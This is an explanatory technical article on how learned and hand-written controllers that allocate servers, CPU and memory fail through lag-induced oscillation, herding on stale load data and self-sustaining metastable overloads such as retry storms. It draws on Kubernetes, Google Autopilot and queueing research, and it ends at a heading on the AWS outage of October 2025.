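# Feedback-loop failures in learned controllers that allocate resources from real-time signals

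## What a learned resource controller is

A resource controller is a program that repeatedly reads measurements from a computer system and uses them to set how the system divides a limited resource, such as servers, processor time, memory or calls to an AI model. In a learned controller, some or all of the decision rule is learned from data or trial and error rather than written by an engineer. Large internet services depend on both kinds because demand changes from minute to minute and nobody can adjust thousands of services manually.

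A controller's decisions change the measurements it reads next. If it adds servers, the load on each server falls, and the controller bases its next decision on that lower load. This feedback loop lets a controller correct its own errors, but it also makes several kinds of failure possible.

### One cycle of an autoscaler

Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across clusters of machines, includes an autoscaler: a controller that adds and removes copies of a service as demand changes. Engineers wrote its rule by hand, and nothing in it is learned. The project's documentation page, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, describes the loop. Every 15 seconds by default, the autoscaler reads a measurement, such as average processor (CPU) use across all copies, and computes:

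new copies = current copies × (measured value / target value), rounded up

Suppose ten copies run at 75% average use and the operator has set a target of 50%. The formula gives 10 × 75/50 = 15, so the autoscaler starts five more. Once the same work is spread over fifteen copies, average use falls to 50% and the formula gives 15 again. By default, the autoscaler keeps the number of copies the same while average use is within 10% of the target, here between 45% and 55%.

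New copies take time to start, so 15 seconds later the ten old ones may still be running at 75%. Applied to fifteen copies, the bare formula now gives 15 × 1.5 = 22.5, rounded up to 23. That adds eight copies for a shortage that the previous decision had already covered. Kubernetes corrects for this by recomputing the average before it scales up, counting copies that are still starting as using no CPU. Ten copies at 75% and five at 0% average 50%, so the autoscaler makes no change.

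In this example, CPU use is the signal, a measurement that the controller reads while the system runs. The formula is the policy, the rule that maps the controller's readings to its actions. Gain is how strongly the controller reacts to a given deviation. Here a reading 50% above target produces 50% more copies, and a rule that added only two would have a lower gain. Lag is the time between a change in the system and when the controller detects it, or between an action and its effect.

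The autoscaler works by negative feedback, which pushes a deviation back towards the target, whereas positive feedback enlarges it. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on Google's internal autoscaler, points out that a slow service can set off either one. Users may give up, which lowers the load, or resend their requests, which raises it. The researchers had no reliable way to predict which would happen, and gave this as a reason not to judge their system by simulation alone.

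### Why small errors cost more near full load

A target of 50% leaves half the processors idle, which looks wasteful. The reason for the slack comes from queueing theory. In its simplest model, a single server receives requests at random moments, λ per second on average, and can complete μ per second on average. Its utilisation is ρ = λ/μ, the fraction of time it is busy. The average time a request spends waiting and being processed is:

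T = 1/(μ − λ) = (1/μ) / (1 − ρ)

Delay therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1 − utilisation). For a server that needs 10 milliseconds of work per request, the formula gives:

| Utilisation | Average time per request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 ms |
| 75% | 40 ms |
| 90% | 100 ms |
| 95% | 200 ms |
| 99% | 1,000 ms |

The effect of underestimating the load by five percentage points depends on how busy the server is. If a controller targets 50% and the server actually runs at 55%, the average rises from 20 to about 22 milliseconds. If it targets 90% and the server runs at 95%, the average doubles from 100 to 200 milliseconds. At 100% the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows for as long as the load lasts.

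Real services differ from the model. In a pool of many servers, delay stays low until closer to full load and then climbs more sharply, but the general shape of the curve is the same. Running closer to full load therefore saves hardware but makes each forecast error, late reading and slow start more harmful.

### Service-level objectives and percentiles

Users of a service care about getting correct answers quickly, not about CPU use. An autoscaler that watches CPU use relies on a proxy signal, which stands in for the goal because nobody can measure the goal in time. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, distinguishes the indicator (a measured quantity such as latency or error rate) from the service-level objective, or SLO, which is the target for it. An SLO might require that 99% of requests get an answer within 200 milliseconds.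 Operators then follow much the same cycle as the autoscaler. They measure the indicator, compare it with the SLO, work out what to change, and change it.

SLOs usually refer to percentiles because averages hide slow requests. Google describes a service that typically answers in about 50 milliseconds, while 5% of requests take 20 times as long. If the rest take exactly 50 milliseconds, the average is 97.5 milliseconds, which meets an objective of "under 100 milliseconds on average" even though one request in twenty takes a second. The 95th percentile (P95) is the value that 95% of measurements do not exceed, and P99 is the value that 99% do not exceed. In this example, P99 is 1,000 milliseconds.

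Percentiles, though, give a controller delayed information. *Autothrottle* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for dividing CPU time among the many small services that make up one application, gives two reasons. A percentile needs a good number of requests to be meaningful, and a request stuck in a queue isn't counted until it finishes or times out. By the time P99 has risen, the queue already exists, and new capacity still has to drain it.

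### Where learning enters

The most modest use of learning is a forecast that feeds a fixed rule. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Meta runs. For each service, the system takes about four days of traffic in half-hour steps (192 data points), separates out the daily pattern and the trend, and fits a linear model to what remains in order to predict traffic for the next half hour. The autoscaler then provisions for the prediction plus α × σ, where σ is the typical size of the model's errors on its training data and α is a safety factor that operators choose. With an illustrative forecast of 1,000 requests per second, σ of 50 and α of 3, it would provide capacity for 1,150 requests per second. The system fits a new model for each prediction.

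Reinforcement learning goes further and trains the policy itself by trial and error, often in a simulator. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, set out the standard formulation. The state is the situation in which the controller acts, say the number of copies, their CPU use and the queue length. The action is what it does: add a copy, remove one, or leave things alone. The reward is a number that scores the result, for instance minus the cost of servers and minus a penalty for missing the SLO. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

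r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose adding an extra copy gives a reward of −1 in each of three steps, and going without it gives a reward of −10 in the third step only. With γ = 0.9, the return is −2.71 for adding the copy and −8.1 for waiting, so the better policy adds it. With γ = 0.1, the returns are −1.11 and −0.1, so the better policy waits for the overload.

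*VERA* (2026) applies the method to memory allocation in Kubernetes. It argues that a method built for sequences of decisions fits the problem because each allocation affects the states that follow. It describes proximal policy optimisation as the usual algorithm for autoscaling. This algorithm keeps training stable by limiting how much one update can change the policy, but that does not guarantee a stable feedback loop when the finished policy runs.

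A router decides which server or AI model handles each request. A learned router can be trained on a record of past requests, choices and results to predict how each option would turn out for the next request. The record contains results only for the options that were chosen, so if a request went to a small AI model, nobody knows what the large one would have answered.

Autothrottle learns in this way, although it sets CPU allocations rather than routes. Once a minute, its learned part reads the request rate and picks one of 81 combinations of targets, which simple hand-written controllers inside each service then try to meet. If the application meets its SLO, the choice receives a penalty between 0 and 1, depending on the CPU allocated. If it misses, the penalty is between 2 and 3, depending on latency, so a miss is always penalized more than extra CPU use. Because the learner observes penalties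 only for the combinations it picks, it has to experiment. It chooses randomly for about the first six hours, during which latency may break the SLO, and afterwards tries a neighbouring combination 10% of the time. This method, called a contextual bandit, assumes that a choice has no consequences beyond its own step. Wang and colleagues chose a one-minute step to let the system settle, but a backlog that lasts longer than a minute would break the assumption.

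The newest variant puts a language model in the control loop. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) gives the model live measurements from a host machine, the meaning of each setting and the recent history, and the model proposes values for up to 41 settings of the Linux operating system. A fast model handles routine steps, a slower one periodically revises the strategy, and a checker validates every proposal before it takes effect. TuxBot uses a language model because earlier tuners treat settings as unrelated numbers. In one test, such a tuner set the processor's minimum speed above its maximum and combined this with other poor choices, and the P99 latency of a cache service reached 54 milliseconds, up from 1.4 near the start. TuxBot is a research prototype, tested on benchmark workloads. In *ORACL* (2026), a language model proposes scaling actions for a cluster, and an optional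 step updates the model from the observed outcome of each action.

### What runs in production

Google's Autopilot is the best-documented learned controller in daily use, and most of it is engineered rules. It sets CPU and memory limits for jobs on Google's internal cloud, and the number of copies for some. A job that exceeds its memory limit may crash, so people who set limits by hand ask for far more than they need. One of Autopilot's recommenders uses machine learning to find something tighter. It runs many simple models side by side, and each looks for the limit L with the lowest total cost:

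w₁ × (usage samples above L) + w₂ × (usage samples below L) + w₃ × (1 if L differs from the previous limit, otherwise 0)

The models differ in how fast they discount old usage and in the safety margin they add. For each job, the recommender keeps a running score of how well each model's recommended limits would have performed and uses the model with the best score, after a further penalty for switching. Its task is easier than that of Autothrottle's learner because, once the usage is known, it can work out how limits it did not choose would have performed, except when a limit was so low that it killed the task.

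Hand-written rules surround this learned core. Job owners can set upper and lower bounds on the limits. Engineers tuned the weights offline against saved usage records and inspected the worst cases manually. An ordinary formula with smoothing sets the number of copies.

Slack is the share of reserved memory that a job leaves unused. Rzadca and colleagues report that it averaged 23% under Autopilot's learned recommender, 31% under its simpler recommender, which uses fixed statistics over recent usage, and 46% or 60% for jobs with manual limits, depending on how strictly the system enforced those limits. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from automating the decision, and a smaller part from learning. This comparison is only suggestive, because Google could not assign large production jobs at random and the groups contained different jobs. In a separate sample of 500 jobs that switched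 to Autopilot, average slack fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of resource use across Google's fleet.

Reports from 2026 describe a similar division of labour. Meta's forecaster makes over 900,000 predictions an hour, and Gao and colleagues credit it with saving an estimated 118,000 servers daily, which is Meta's own figure. Google has also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve code, to evolve a rule for choosing machines in Borg, its cluster scheduler. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), the search ran in a simulator built from past workloads, and the learning ended before Google deployed the rule across its fleet.

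Khilji and colleagues state that reinforcement learning for this kind of work "is not used in production at scale". They class Autopilot as a heuristic with machine learning added, and list routing as a task handled by hand-written rules. Outsiders can hardly verify such a broad negative claim because companies choose what they publish, but the deployments at Google and Meta are consistent with it. The claim does not settle whether learned controllers perform worse than hand-tuned ones.

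### Five failures that can look alike

When a service under a controller slows down, the cause may lie in any of several places, and the remedies differ.

The correction itself may be unstable. The controller receives an accurate signal and adjusts in the right direction, but too strongly or too late, so the number of copies swings above and below what the load requires. The jump to 23 copies in the earlier example would be the start of such a swing.

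An overload may instead sustain itself, even while the number of copies of the service stays steady. A short surge slows the service, client programs resend their requests, and the repeated requests keep the service slow after the surge has passed. Engineers call this a metastable failure.

A hand-written autoscaler can suffer four of the five failures, but distorted data is a problem only for controllers that learn. If a controller has kept a service below 60% use for a year, its records contain nothing about how the service behaves at 80%, so a model trained on them has to extrapolate.

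A controller can hold its signal exactly on target when the signal is the wrong one. The Kubernetes project warns that this can happen with its autoscaler. A copy of an application may consist of several containers, and if one is overloaded while the copy's total usage looks acceptable, the autoscaler adds no copies.

A controller can also cause harm that neither its objective nor any monitor records. Raising one job's memory limit on a Google machine can force out lower-priority tasks, which move to other machines and may displace more tasks there. Google's engineers knew about this effect, so they added a penalty for changing limits to Autopilot's cost formula, but a controller has no such penalty for effects its designers did not foresee.

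## How delay turns correction into oscillation

A controller that acts on old readings can repeat a correction it has already made. In the earlier example, ten copies run at 75% CPU use, and the service needs fifteen to reach the target of 50%. If every reading is one step old and Kubernetes makes no allowance for copies still starting, the formula takes the service from ten copies to 15, 22.5, 22.5, 15, 10 and 10 (unrounded), then repeats the cycle, even though the load never changes. At the extremes, the service has a third fewer copies than it needs or 50% more.

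### How much gain a lag allows

A short equation shows when this happens. Let e(t) be the error at step t, meaning the distance from the target, and let the controller remove a fraction k of whatever error it reads. If its readings are d steps old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d)

Here k is the gain and d is the lag. Without lag, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks when k is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.8, an error of 10 becomes 2, then 0.4, then 0.08.

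Now give the same controller a lag of two steps, and let a surge push a system that was on target to an error of 10:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

The controller still reads zero for two steps and does nothing. Its first correction reduces the error from 10 to 2. But the next two readings date from before that correction and still show 10, so the controller subtracts 8 twice more. The error swings to −15.6, then to +21.5, and reaches −32 at step 15.

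The limit on the gain lies where a swing neither grows nor dies away. One can write such a swing as e(t) = zᵗ, where z = cos θ + i·sin θ is a complex number of size 1 and θ is the angle through which the swing turns at each step. Putting this into the equation and dividing by zᵗ⁻ᵈ gives:

zᵈ(z − 1) = −k

Both sides must agree in size and in direction. The size of z − 1 is 2·sin(θ/2), so k = 2·sin(θ/2). The left side points at the angle dθ + θ/2 + π/2, while −k is a negative number and points at π. Equating these angles gives θ = π/(2d + 1), and other solutions need a larger k. The error therefore settles only if:

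0 < k < 2·sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

One full oscillation at the limit takes 2π/θ = 4d + 2 steps. The last column below gives a stricter limit, dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹. Up to this stricter limit, the error shrinks to zero without overshooting.

| Lag in steps | Gain must stay below | Length of a swing at that limit | Highest gain without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps | 0.25 |
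| 2 | 0.62 | 10 steps | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22 steps | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 steps | 0.04 |

The Kubernetes formula has a gain of exactly 1 if the error is the logarithm of measured use over target use, because multiplying the number of copies by that ratio lowers the error by the full amount measured. With a lag of one step, the formula on its own is exactly at the limit of stability, so the opening example repeats every six steps without growing or shrinking.

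Operators can also use the table as a rough diagnostic. Near the limit, a swing lasts about four times as long as the lag, so if the number of copies rises and falls every ten minutes, a lag of around two and a half minutes is a plausible cause. Reading the signal more often does not fix the problem by itself. A 30-second lag is two steps for a controller that acts every 15 seconds but six steps for one that acts every 5 seconds, and the permitted gain per step falls from 0.62 to 0.24.

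In a real system the swings cannot grow forever, because the number of copies has a minimum and a maximum. Khilji and colleagues simulated two hand-written autoscalers whose readings arrived ten seconds late. The first, a plain threshold controller, swung back and forth between its bounds, and the load repeatedly reached about three times what the running copies could handle. This controller had worked with lags of up to two seconds but failed at five or more. The second, built to the Kubernetes specification, settled near its target of 50%. When a learned autoscaler was compared with this second controller, its apparent advantage under lag shrank roughly fortyfold. On-off decisions are especially prone to such swings because they ignore the size of the error. Health checks that flipped between pass and fail caused similar trouble during the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025.

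### Herding on old information

Routers can oscillate together even when each makes only small decisions. One router that sends one request to the least busy server barely changes that server's load. But if a hundred routers read the same outdated load figures, they all choose the same server and together behave like a single controller with a hundred times the gain.

Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* analyses this with a simple model. Tasks arrive at random at n servers, and each takes one unit of time on average. A bulletin board shows the length of every queue but is updated only every T units of time. Tasks cannot communicate with one another, so the board is their only source of information about the queues. The paper compares hand-written rules: pick a server at random, pick the server with the shortest posted queue, or pick the one with the shortest posted queue among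 two or three random servers.

Sending each task to the server with the shortest queue works best when the board is current. With 100 servers at 90% load, however, it does worse than choosing at random even for quite small values of T, the time between updates measured in average task times. If T is 10, about 900 tasks arrive between updates. If ten servers show an empty queue, each receives about 90 of those tasks and can finish only about ten. At the next update those servers show the longest queues, so new tasks go to other servers. Mitzenmacher compares this to a supermarket that announces a new checkout, which quickly becomes the longest queue in the shop.

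Choosing the better of two random servers avoids most of this. At 90% load, a random choice gives an average time of 10 units by the queue formula given earlier. When each task was assigned using figures exactly T units old, the better of two averaged 3.2 units for T = 1, 4.9 for T = 5 and 6.7 for T = 10. The rule works because a server appears in only about 2/n of the pairs, so it never receives more than twice the average flow, however short its posted queue. In the example above, the ten apparently idle servers would get at most 18 tasks each instead of 90. Looking at three servers raises that limit to three times the average flow, which helps explain why two choices beat three over a wide range of T. When the information is very old, choosing one server at random works better than comparing two.

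Mitzenmacher also simulated a mix in which some tasks go to the shortest posted queue while the rest choose between two. For T = 5, when 1% of tasks went to the shortest posted queue, they averaged 4.7 units, compared with 5.0 for the others. When 25% did, they averaged 7.2, compared with 5.7 for the others, and the average over all tasks rose from 4.9 to 6.1. An operator who tests an aggressive router on 1% of traffic could therefore measure a real improvement that turns into a loss when the router handles a larger share.

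Herding also occurred in practice. TranSend, a 1990s web service that ran on a cluster of machines, assigned tasks using hand-written rules and periodic load updates, and its developers saw "rapid oscillations in queue lengths". They solved the problem by having the system count each task toward its server's load as soon as it assigned the task, without waiting for the next update.

None of these routers was learned, but herding needs only many senders that apply the same rule to the same old figures. Copies of one learned router that share a delayed load table should therefore herd too, although this is an inference. There is also no simple optimal rule for a learned router to imitate. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) recounts a 1995 proof that, with two servers, joining the queue with the shortest expected length is optimal if the information is one time unit old. This rule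 is no longer optimal when the information is older, and in 2019 researchers still listed load balancing on delayed information as an open problem.

### Learned controllers with late or missing information

A trained policy faces the same limit on gain as a hand-written one because it sits in the same loop. *From Data Center Resource Allocation to Control Theory and Back* describes experiments in scaling data centre applications with threshold rules and with reinforcement learning, both of which were hard to get right. The paper concludes that a controller is bound to fail if its design ignores how the system reacts "both in time and in amplitude", which correspond to the lag and the gain.

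Asadi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers*, studied two autoscalers trained with proximal policy optimisation on real and synthetic workloads. They report unstable policies and worse performance, and name three causes: workloads and systems drift away from what the policy saw in training, other actions by the cluster software obscure the effects of the autoscaler's actions, and metrics arrive late and unreliably. Because delay is only one of these causes, the instability they report does not show the effect of delay alone.

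A more specific case comes from outside resource allocation. In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) had a pretrained language model control the settings of a training job while the job ran. The job taught a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Rao and Advani deliberately started it with settings that made the arm explore too much and penalised collisions too little. When those settings were left unchanged, the arm reached its target safely in 12% of the final tests.

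The manager had 24 opportunities to intervene in each run. Each time, it received the latest measurements and a list of its earlier changes, with the result it had expected from each and what followed. It could change several settings, each by a limited amount. Over three runs, it intervened an average of 14 times per run, and safe success rose to 76%. When Rao and Advani removed the list, the manager intervened at all 24 opportunities. It kept lowering the arm's exploration and raising the collision penalty before the effects of its earlier changes could show, and safe success ended at 66%.

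This is the repeated correction from the equation, made by a controller with no record of its past actions. The evidence is thin, because the version without the list ran only once, and some of the gap between 66% and 76% may be chance. Even without the list, the manager did far better than the untouched settings. The limits on each step may have helped, since they cap the gain, but Rao and Advani did not test that separately. The job was a training run rather than a pool of servers, so applying the result to autoscalers is an inference.

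Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the age of the readings directly in *FSPO*. FSPO is a learned controller that also steers a training job, here reinforcement learning for a language model. At each interval, it reads measurements such as the average reward and the model's distance from its starting point, then picks one of three bundles of settings. Hu and colleagues ran the tests on a simulated benchmark with eight decisions per case and repeated two of the tests on a real 3-billion-parameter model. The benchmark columns show the change from full feedback on cases held out from tuning. A violation is an interval that broke a stability rule.

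| What the controller read | Change in benchmark progress | Change in violation rate | Accuracy of the real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings | – | – | 66.1% |
| Readings one interval old | −0.14 | +2.6 points | 64.4% |
| The first readings, repeated throughout | −0.25 | +3.7 points | 62.8% |
| Current readings from a different, similar case | −0.29 | +4.4 points | – |

On the real model, delaying the readings by one interval reduced accuracy about half as much as never updating them. Shuffling was the most harmful change on the benchmark, even though the shuffled readings were current and had realistic values. A controller evidently needs readings from the job it is steering, and plausible readings from another job can be worse than old ones from its own. The tests don't show oscillation. With three bundles and eight decisions, a swing has little room to grow, so the losses probably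 come from choices that suited an earlier state of the job. Stale readings can evidently reduce performance without causing a swing that an operator could notice.

### What the remedies cost

Lowering the gain is the most direct remedy, but it slows correction. With a lag of two steps, a gain of about 0.15 avoids overshoot, but an error of 10 then takes eleven steps to fall below 1, compared with two steps for a controller with a gain of 0.8 and no lag. If the error is a shortage of servers, requests pile up during the extra steps.

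A tolerance band, such as the 10% band in Kubernetes, stops the controller from reacting to small changes in CPU use. It does not stop a swing that is already large, like the one in the opening example, where readings range from 33% to 75%, well outside the band. The band does more harm when servers are fuller. With a target of 50%, CPU use can rise to 55% before the controller acts, which hardly matters. With a target of 90%, it can rise to 99%, where the simple queue model gives an average delay of 1,000 milliseconds, compared with 100 milliseconds at the target.

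A stabilisation window makes the controller wait before it acts on a change. Kubernetes adds copies without waiting, but when it removes them it uses the highest recommendation from the past 300 seconds, so a single low reading cannot trigger a cut. This asymmetry is sensible because keeping spare servers mostly costs money and usually does less harm than having too few. A window on adding copies would also slow the response to a real surge.

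Khilji and colleagues simulated their Kubernetes-style controller under the ten-second lag with and without the 300-second window. At targets of 40% and 50%, removing the window made the controller cheaper relative to the same learned autoscaler and did not bring back the wild swings seen with the threshold controller. One likely reason is that the controller acts only every 15 seconds, so if copies start quickly, a reading ten seconds old already reflects its last action. If copies took a minute to start, the window might well have been worth its cost.

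A more precise fix is for the controller to remember its recent corrections and subtract from each reading those it made after the reading was taken. In the example with a gain of 0.8 and a lag of two, the error then goes 10, 10, 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08. The controller still reacts to the surge two steps late, but after that it works as if there were no lag. Kubernetes does something similar when it counts copies that are still starting as using no CPU, as did TranSend when it counted tasks as soon as they were assigned. In Mitzenmacher's simulations of 100 servers, this kind of counting beat the better-of-two rule by a clear margin when updates were rare.

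This method's weakness is that it relies on actions having their expected effect. If five new copies get stuck while starting, Kubernetes may keep counting them and calculate an average of 50%, even though the ten working copies are still at 75%. A second surge during the lag is also hard to detect, because the controller treats the corrections under way as sufficient until new readings arrive.

Randomising the choice of server breaks up herds with little loss of speed. Mitzenmacher found that varying the age of the information also helped a great deal, because tasks that arrived at the same moment were then assigned using different figures and went to different places. Randomisation sends some requests to busier servers than necessary, which has no benefit when the figures are fresh. It also helps only where many senders act separately, so it does not help a single autoscaler that overshoots.

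### Whether training with lag is enough

Training in a simulator that delays the readings might make these remedies unnecessary. A policy that overshoots would earn a poor reward, so trial and error should produce one that allows for the delay.

*Learning Mean-Field Control for Delayed Information Load Balancing in Large Queuing Systems* (Tahir, Cui and Koeppl, 2022) provides evidence that including the delay in the training model can work. It used reinforcement learning to train a routing policy for systems with many senders and many servers. Each sender sees the queues of a few randomly chosen servers, updated at fixed intervals, and the reward penalises every job that a full queue turns away. At intermediate delays, the learned policy beat both the shortest-queue rule and random assignment. Learning would be expected to help there because the shortest-queue rule is best with no delay,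 random assignment is best with extremely long delays, and the best policy in between is a mixture that is hard to write by hand.

But the policy must be able to observe what it needs during training. In the example with memory, the controller reads an error of 10 three times in a row, and the right corrections are 8, then 1.6, then 0.32. A policy that receives only the latest reading has to respond the same way each time. More training cannot fix this, although it can teach the policy to use a lower gain and accept the slower response. In reinforcement learning terms, the state has to include the actions whose effects are not yet visible. Asadi and colleagues similarly describe autoscaling as partially observable, meaning that the controller's readings do not fully reveal its situation. Rao and Advani's manager did better when it had this information, although they supplied it in the prompt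 rather than through training.

The lag in operation must also resemble the lag in training. If the lag grows from two steps to four while the controller with memory still subtracts only its last two corrections, the error first falls to 0.08. Then the controller reads the old surge again, no longer subtracts the corrections it already made for it, and drives the error down to about −9. A learned policy that has absorbed a fixed delay could fail in the same way. Training on a range of delays should help, but the policy must then either infer the current delay from recent history or be cautious enough for the longest one.

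A policy that keeps learning while it runs might adapt to a new delay. Khilji and colleagues found that, under a ten-second lag, one learned autoscaler beat the plain threshold controller while it was still learning and lost to it when they froze the policy. But the frozen version cost about three times as much even with no lag, so freezing had damaged the policy in general. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that continued learning helps a policy cope with delay.

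Lag is also likely to grow during an overload, when it does the most harm. New copies start more slowly when a cluster is short of machines. Latency figures leave out requests that are still waiting, so they become more out of date as the queue lengthens. A policy trained mostly on normal traffic has learned to work with shorter delays than those that occur in an overload.

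## How an overload keeps itself going

An overload normally ends soon after its cause does. Once a surge passes, for example, the servers clear the remaining queue. In a metastable failure the service stays overloaded after the cause has gone, because its own reactions to the overload keep adding work or removing capacity. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term.

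Such a failure starts with a trigger, like a surge in traffic, a faulty update or a power cut. The positive feedback loop that prolongs it is called the sustaining effect. Bronson and colleagues treat the loop as the root cause because many triggers can lead to the same loop, so removing one leaves the others. Brooker (2021), commenting on their paper, calls these states "down but up" because the machines are running but users get little useful work from them.

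Metastable failure is easy to confuse with the swings caused by too much gain, because both sustain themselves. A controller whose gain is too high for its lag has no steady state to return to, so even a tiny disturbance grows. A service at risk of metastable failure returns to its healthy state after small disturbances, and only a large or long one pushes it into a lasting overloaded state.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. They marked some cases as only plausible because the reports gave so little detail. The outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. In more than half of the cases, client programs sustained the failure by resending requests that had failed or gone unanswered.

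### A retry storm in numbers

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop with a small model. A server can handle 35 messages per step, in order of arrival. Clients send 30 new requests per step and repeat each unanswered request every four steps until an answer arrives. The server handles these repeats even if it has already answered the original request.

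The critical backlog is 4 × 35 = 140 messages. A new request gets its answer before the client resends it if the backlog is below this level, but is resent at least once if the backlog is above it. Users' 30 requests per step then produce at least 60 messages per step, and only 35 of those can be handled.

Suppose a surge doubles new requests to 60 per step. The table shows the backlog over time for a four-step surge and an eight-step surge.

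| Backlog at the end of step | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge of four steps | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Surge of eight steps | 100 | 200 | 365 | 465 | 600 | 820 |

The shorter surge causes plain overload. No client waits long enough to resend anything, and the backlog shrinks by five messages per step until it is gone. The longer surge takes the backlog past 140 in its sixth step. From step 9 onwards, clients again send only 30 new requests per step, as they did before the surge, but they also resend earlier requests, so the backlog keeps growing. Once waits pass eight steps, clients send each request at least three times, which makes at least 90 messages per step.

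The server is fully busy throughout, handling 35 messages per step, up from 30 before the surge. But when half of the messages are repeats, only 17 or 18 of the 35 are original requests, and when two thirds are repeats, fewer than 12 are.

Limiting the number of repeats does not necessarily prevent the failure. Huang and colleagues give a condition under which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

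normal load < normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If clients may repeat each request only once, w_L is 2, and with no loss of capacity the server is safe below 35/2 = 17.5 new requests per step. With two repeats allowed, the limit is 11.7. At 30 requests per step, the server is in what Bronson and colleagues call the vulnerable state, where it works normally until a large enough trigger occurs. Operators accept this because guaranteed safety would mean leaving at least half of the server's capacity unused.

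### Two explanations

Huang and colleagues classify metastable failures by their trigger and by the feedback loop that sustains them. Each can either add load or reduce capacity, which gives four combinations. Retries are a loop that adds load. In one of their examples of a loop that reduces capacity, a database can handle 300 requests per second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests from memory lets the service accept up to 3,000. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database. By the time the database answers, the web server has timed out those requests and does not store the answers, so the cache stays empty.

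Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that this scheme describes symptoms and leaves out failures that do not look like overload. Their account starts from components that each work properly alone. Each component has a measure of how far it is from its goal, and its own actions never increase that measure. For the server, the measure is the number of messages beyond what it can handle in one step. For the clients, it is the number of unanswered requests above a normal level.

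A metastable fault exists when such components form a loop in which each one's corrective actions can push the next further from its goal, or fail to bring it closer. Clients resend unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through its queue in order, but many of its answers are to repeats that no longer matter, so the number of unanswered requests does not fall.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, in their model, a metastable failure cannot happen without a metastable fault, though a system can contain the fault and still recover. The order in which helpful and harmful actions take effect decides the outcome, and their remedy for the retry storm changes that order. If the server handles original requests before repeats, the backlog of originals shrinks by 35 − 30 = 5 per step, however many repeats arrive. Eventually clients get their answers within four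 steps and stop resending. Clients could also end the storm by waiting longer before each further attempt, but this makes some answers slower.

A second case comes from a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. Each server was supposed to send a regular signal to the cluster manager, a controller that kept a minimum number of servers active. When a signal did not arrive, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the others became overloaded and too busy to send their signals. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so the load fell on even fewer machines, which also stopped sending signals. When the replacements started, they soon became overloaded too. The number of active servers rose and fell indefinitely, even after the crashed machines had recovered.

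This failure was both oscillatory and metastable, and delay helped cause it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues address it by delaying each sleep command until the wake-ups already under way have taken effect. Reordering requests would not have helped. The added delay must exceed the time a server needs to wake plus the time the manager waits for a signal, or 70 seconds with illustrative values of 60 and 10. The researchers prove that this manager always recovers after a temporary series of crashes, assuming servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough are active. The proof applies to a model of the incident, and the platform may not meet that assumption.

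### What a formal model can predict

The simple queue formula used earlier to relate delay to utilisation cannot produce a metastable failure. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that a queue without retries either drains or fills, depending only on whether requests arrive more slowly or faster than the server can handle them. Their analysis also tracks the number of requests waiting to be retried, and calculates how this number and the queue length are likely to change from any starting point.

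In the main example, a server handles 10 requests per second on average and receives 9.5. A client that has waited 9 seconds tries again, up to three times. In a simulation, the arrival rate rose to 20 per second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later. When the rate instead dropped to 8 per second after the surge, the queue emptied quickly.

The method predicts which settings put a service at risk, how long recovery will take, and how much traffic an operator must turn away to speed up recovery. With the other settings unchanged, the example is metastable at arrival rates between about 9 and 10.5 requests per second. The queue reliably drains at lower rates and fills at higher ones. The example is also metastable when the queue can hold more than about 90 requests, because a queue of 90 takes 9 seconds to clear at 10 requests per second, and clients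 start to retry after 9 seconds. A service that keeps a shorter queue and refuses the excess requests may therefore recover faster than one that accepts them all.

Metastable states in this model last a very long time but are not permanent, because random variation eventually empties the queue. For a model of two connected servers, based loosely on an industrial service, the estimated settling time was 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

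The model works with averages, and its uncorrected predictions differed from those of a detailed simulation. Alvaro and colleagues had to adjust the arrival rate to 9.43 and the timeout to 10.54 seconds before the two agreed closely. The method also covers only loops that someone thought to include. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines such models with simulators and emulators of real services, so that engineers can refine a prediction step by step.

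### Two loops in the AWS outage of October 2025

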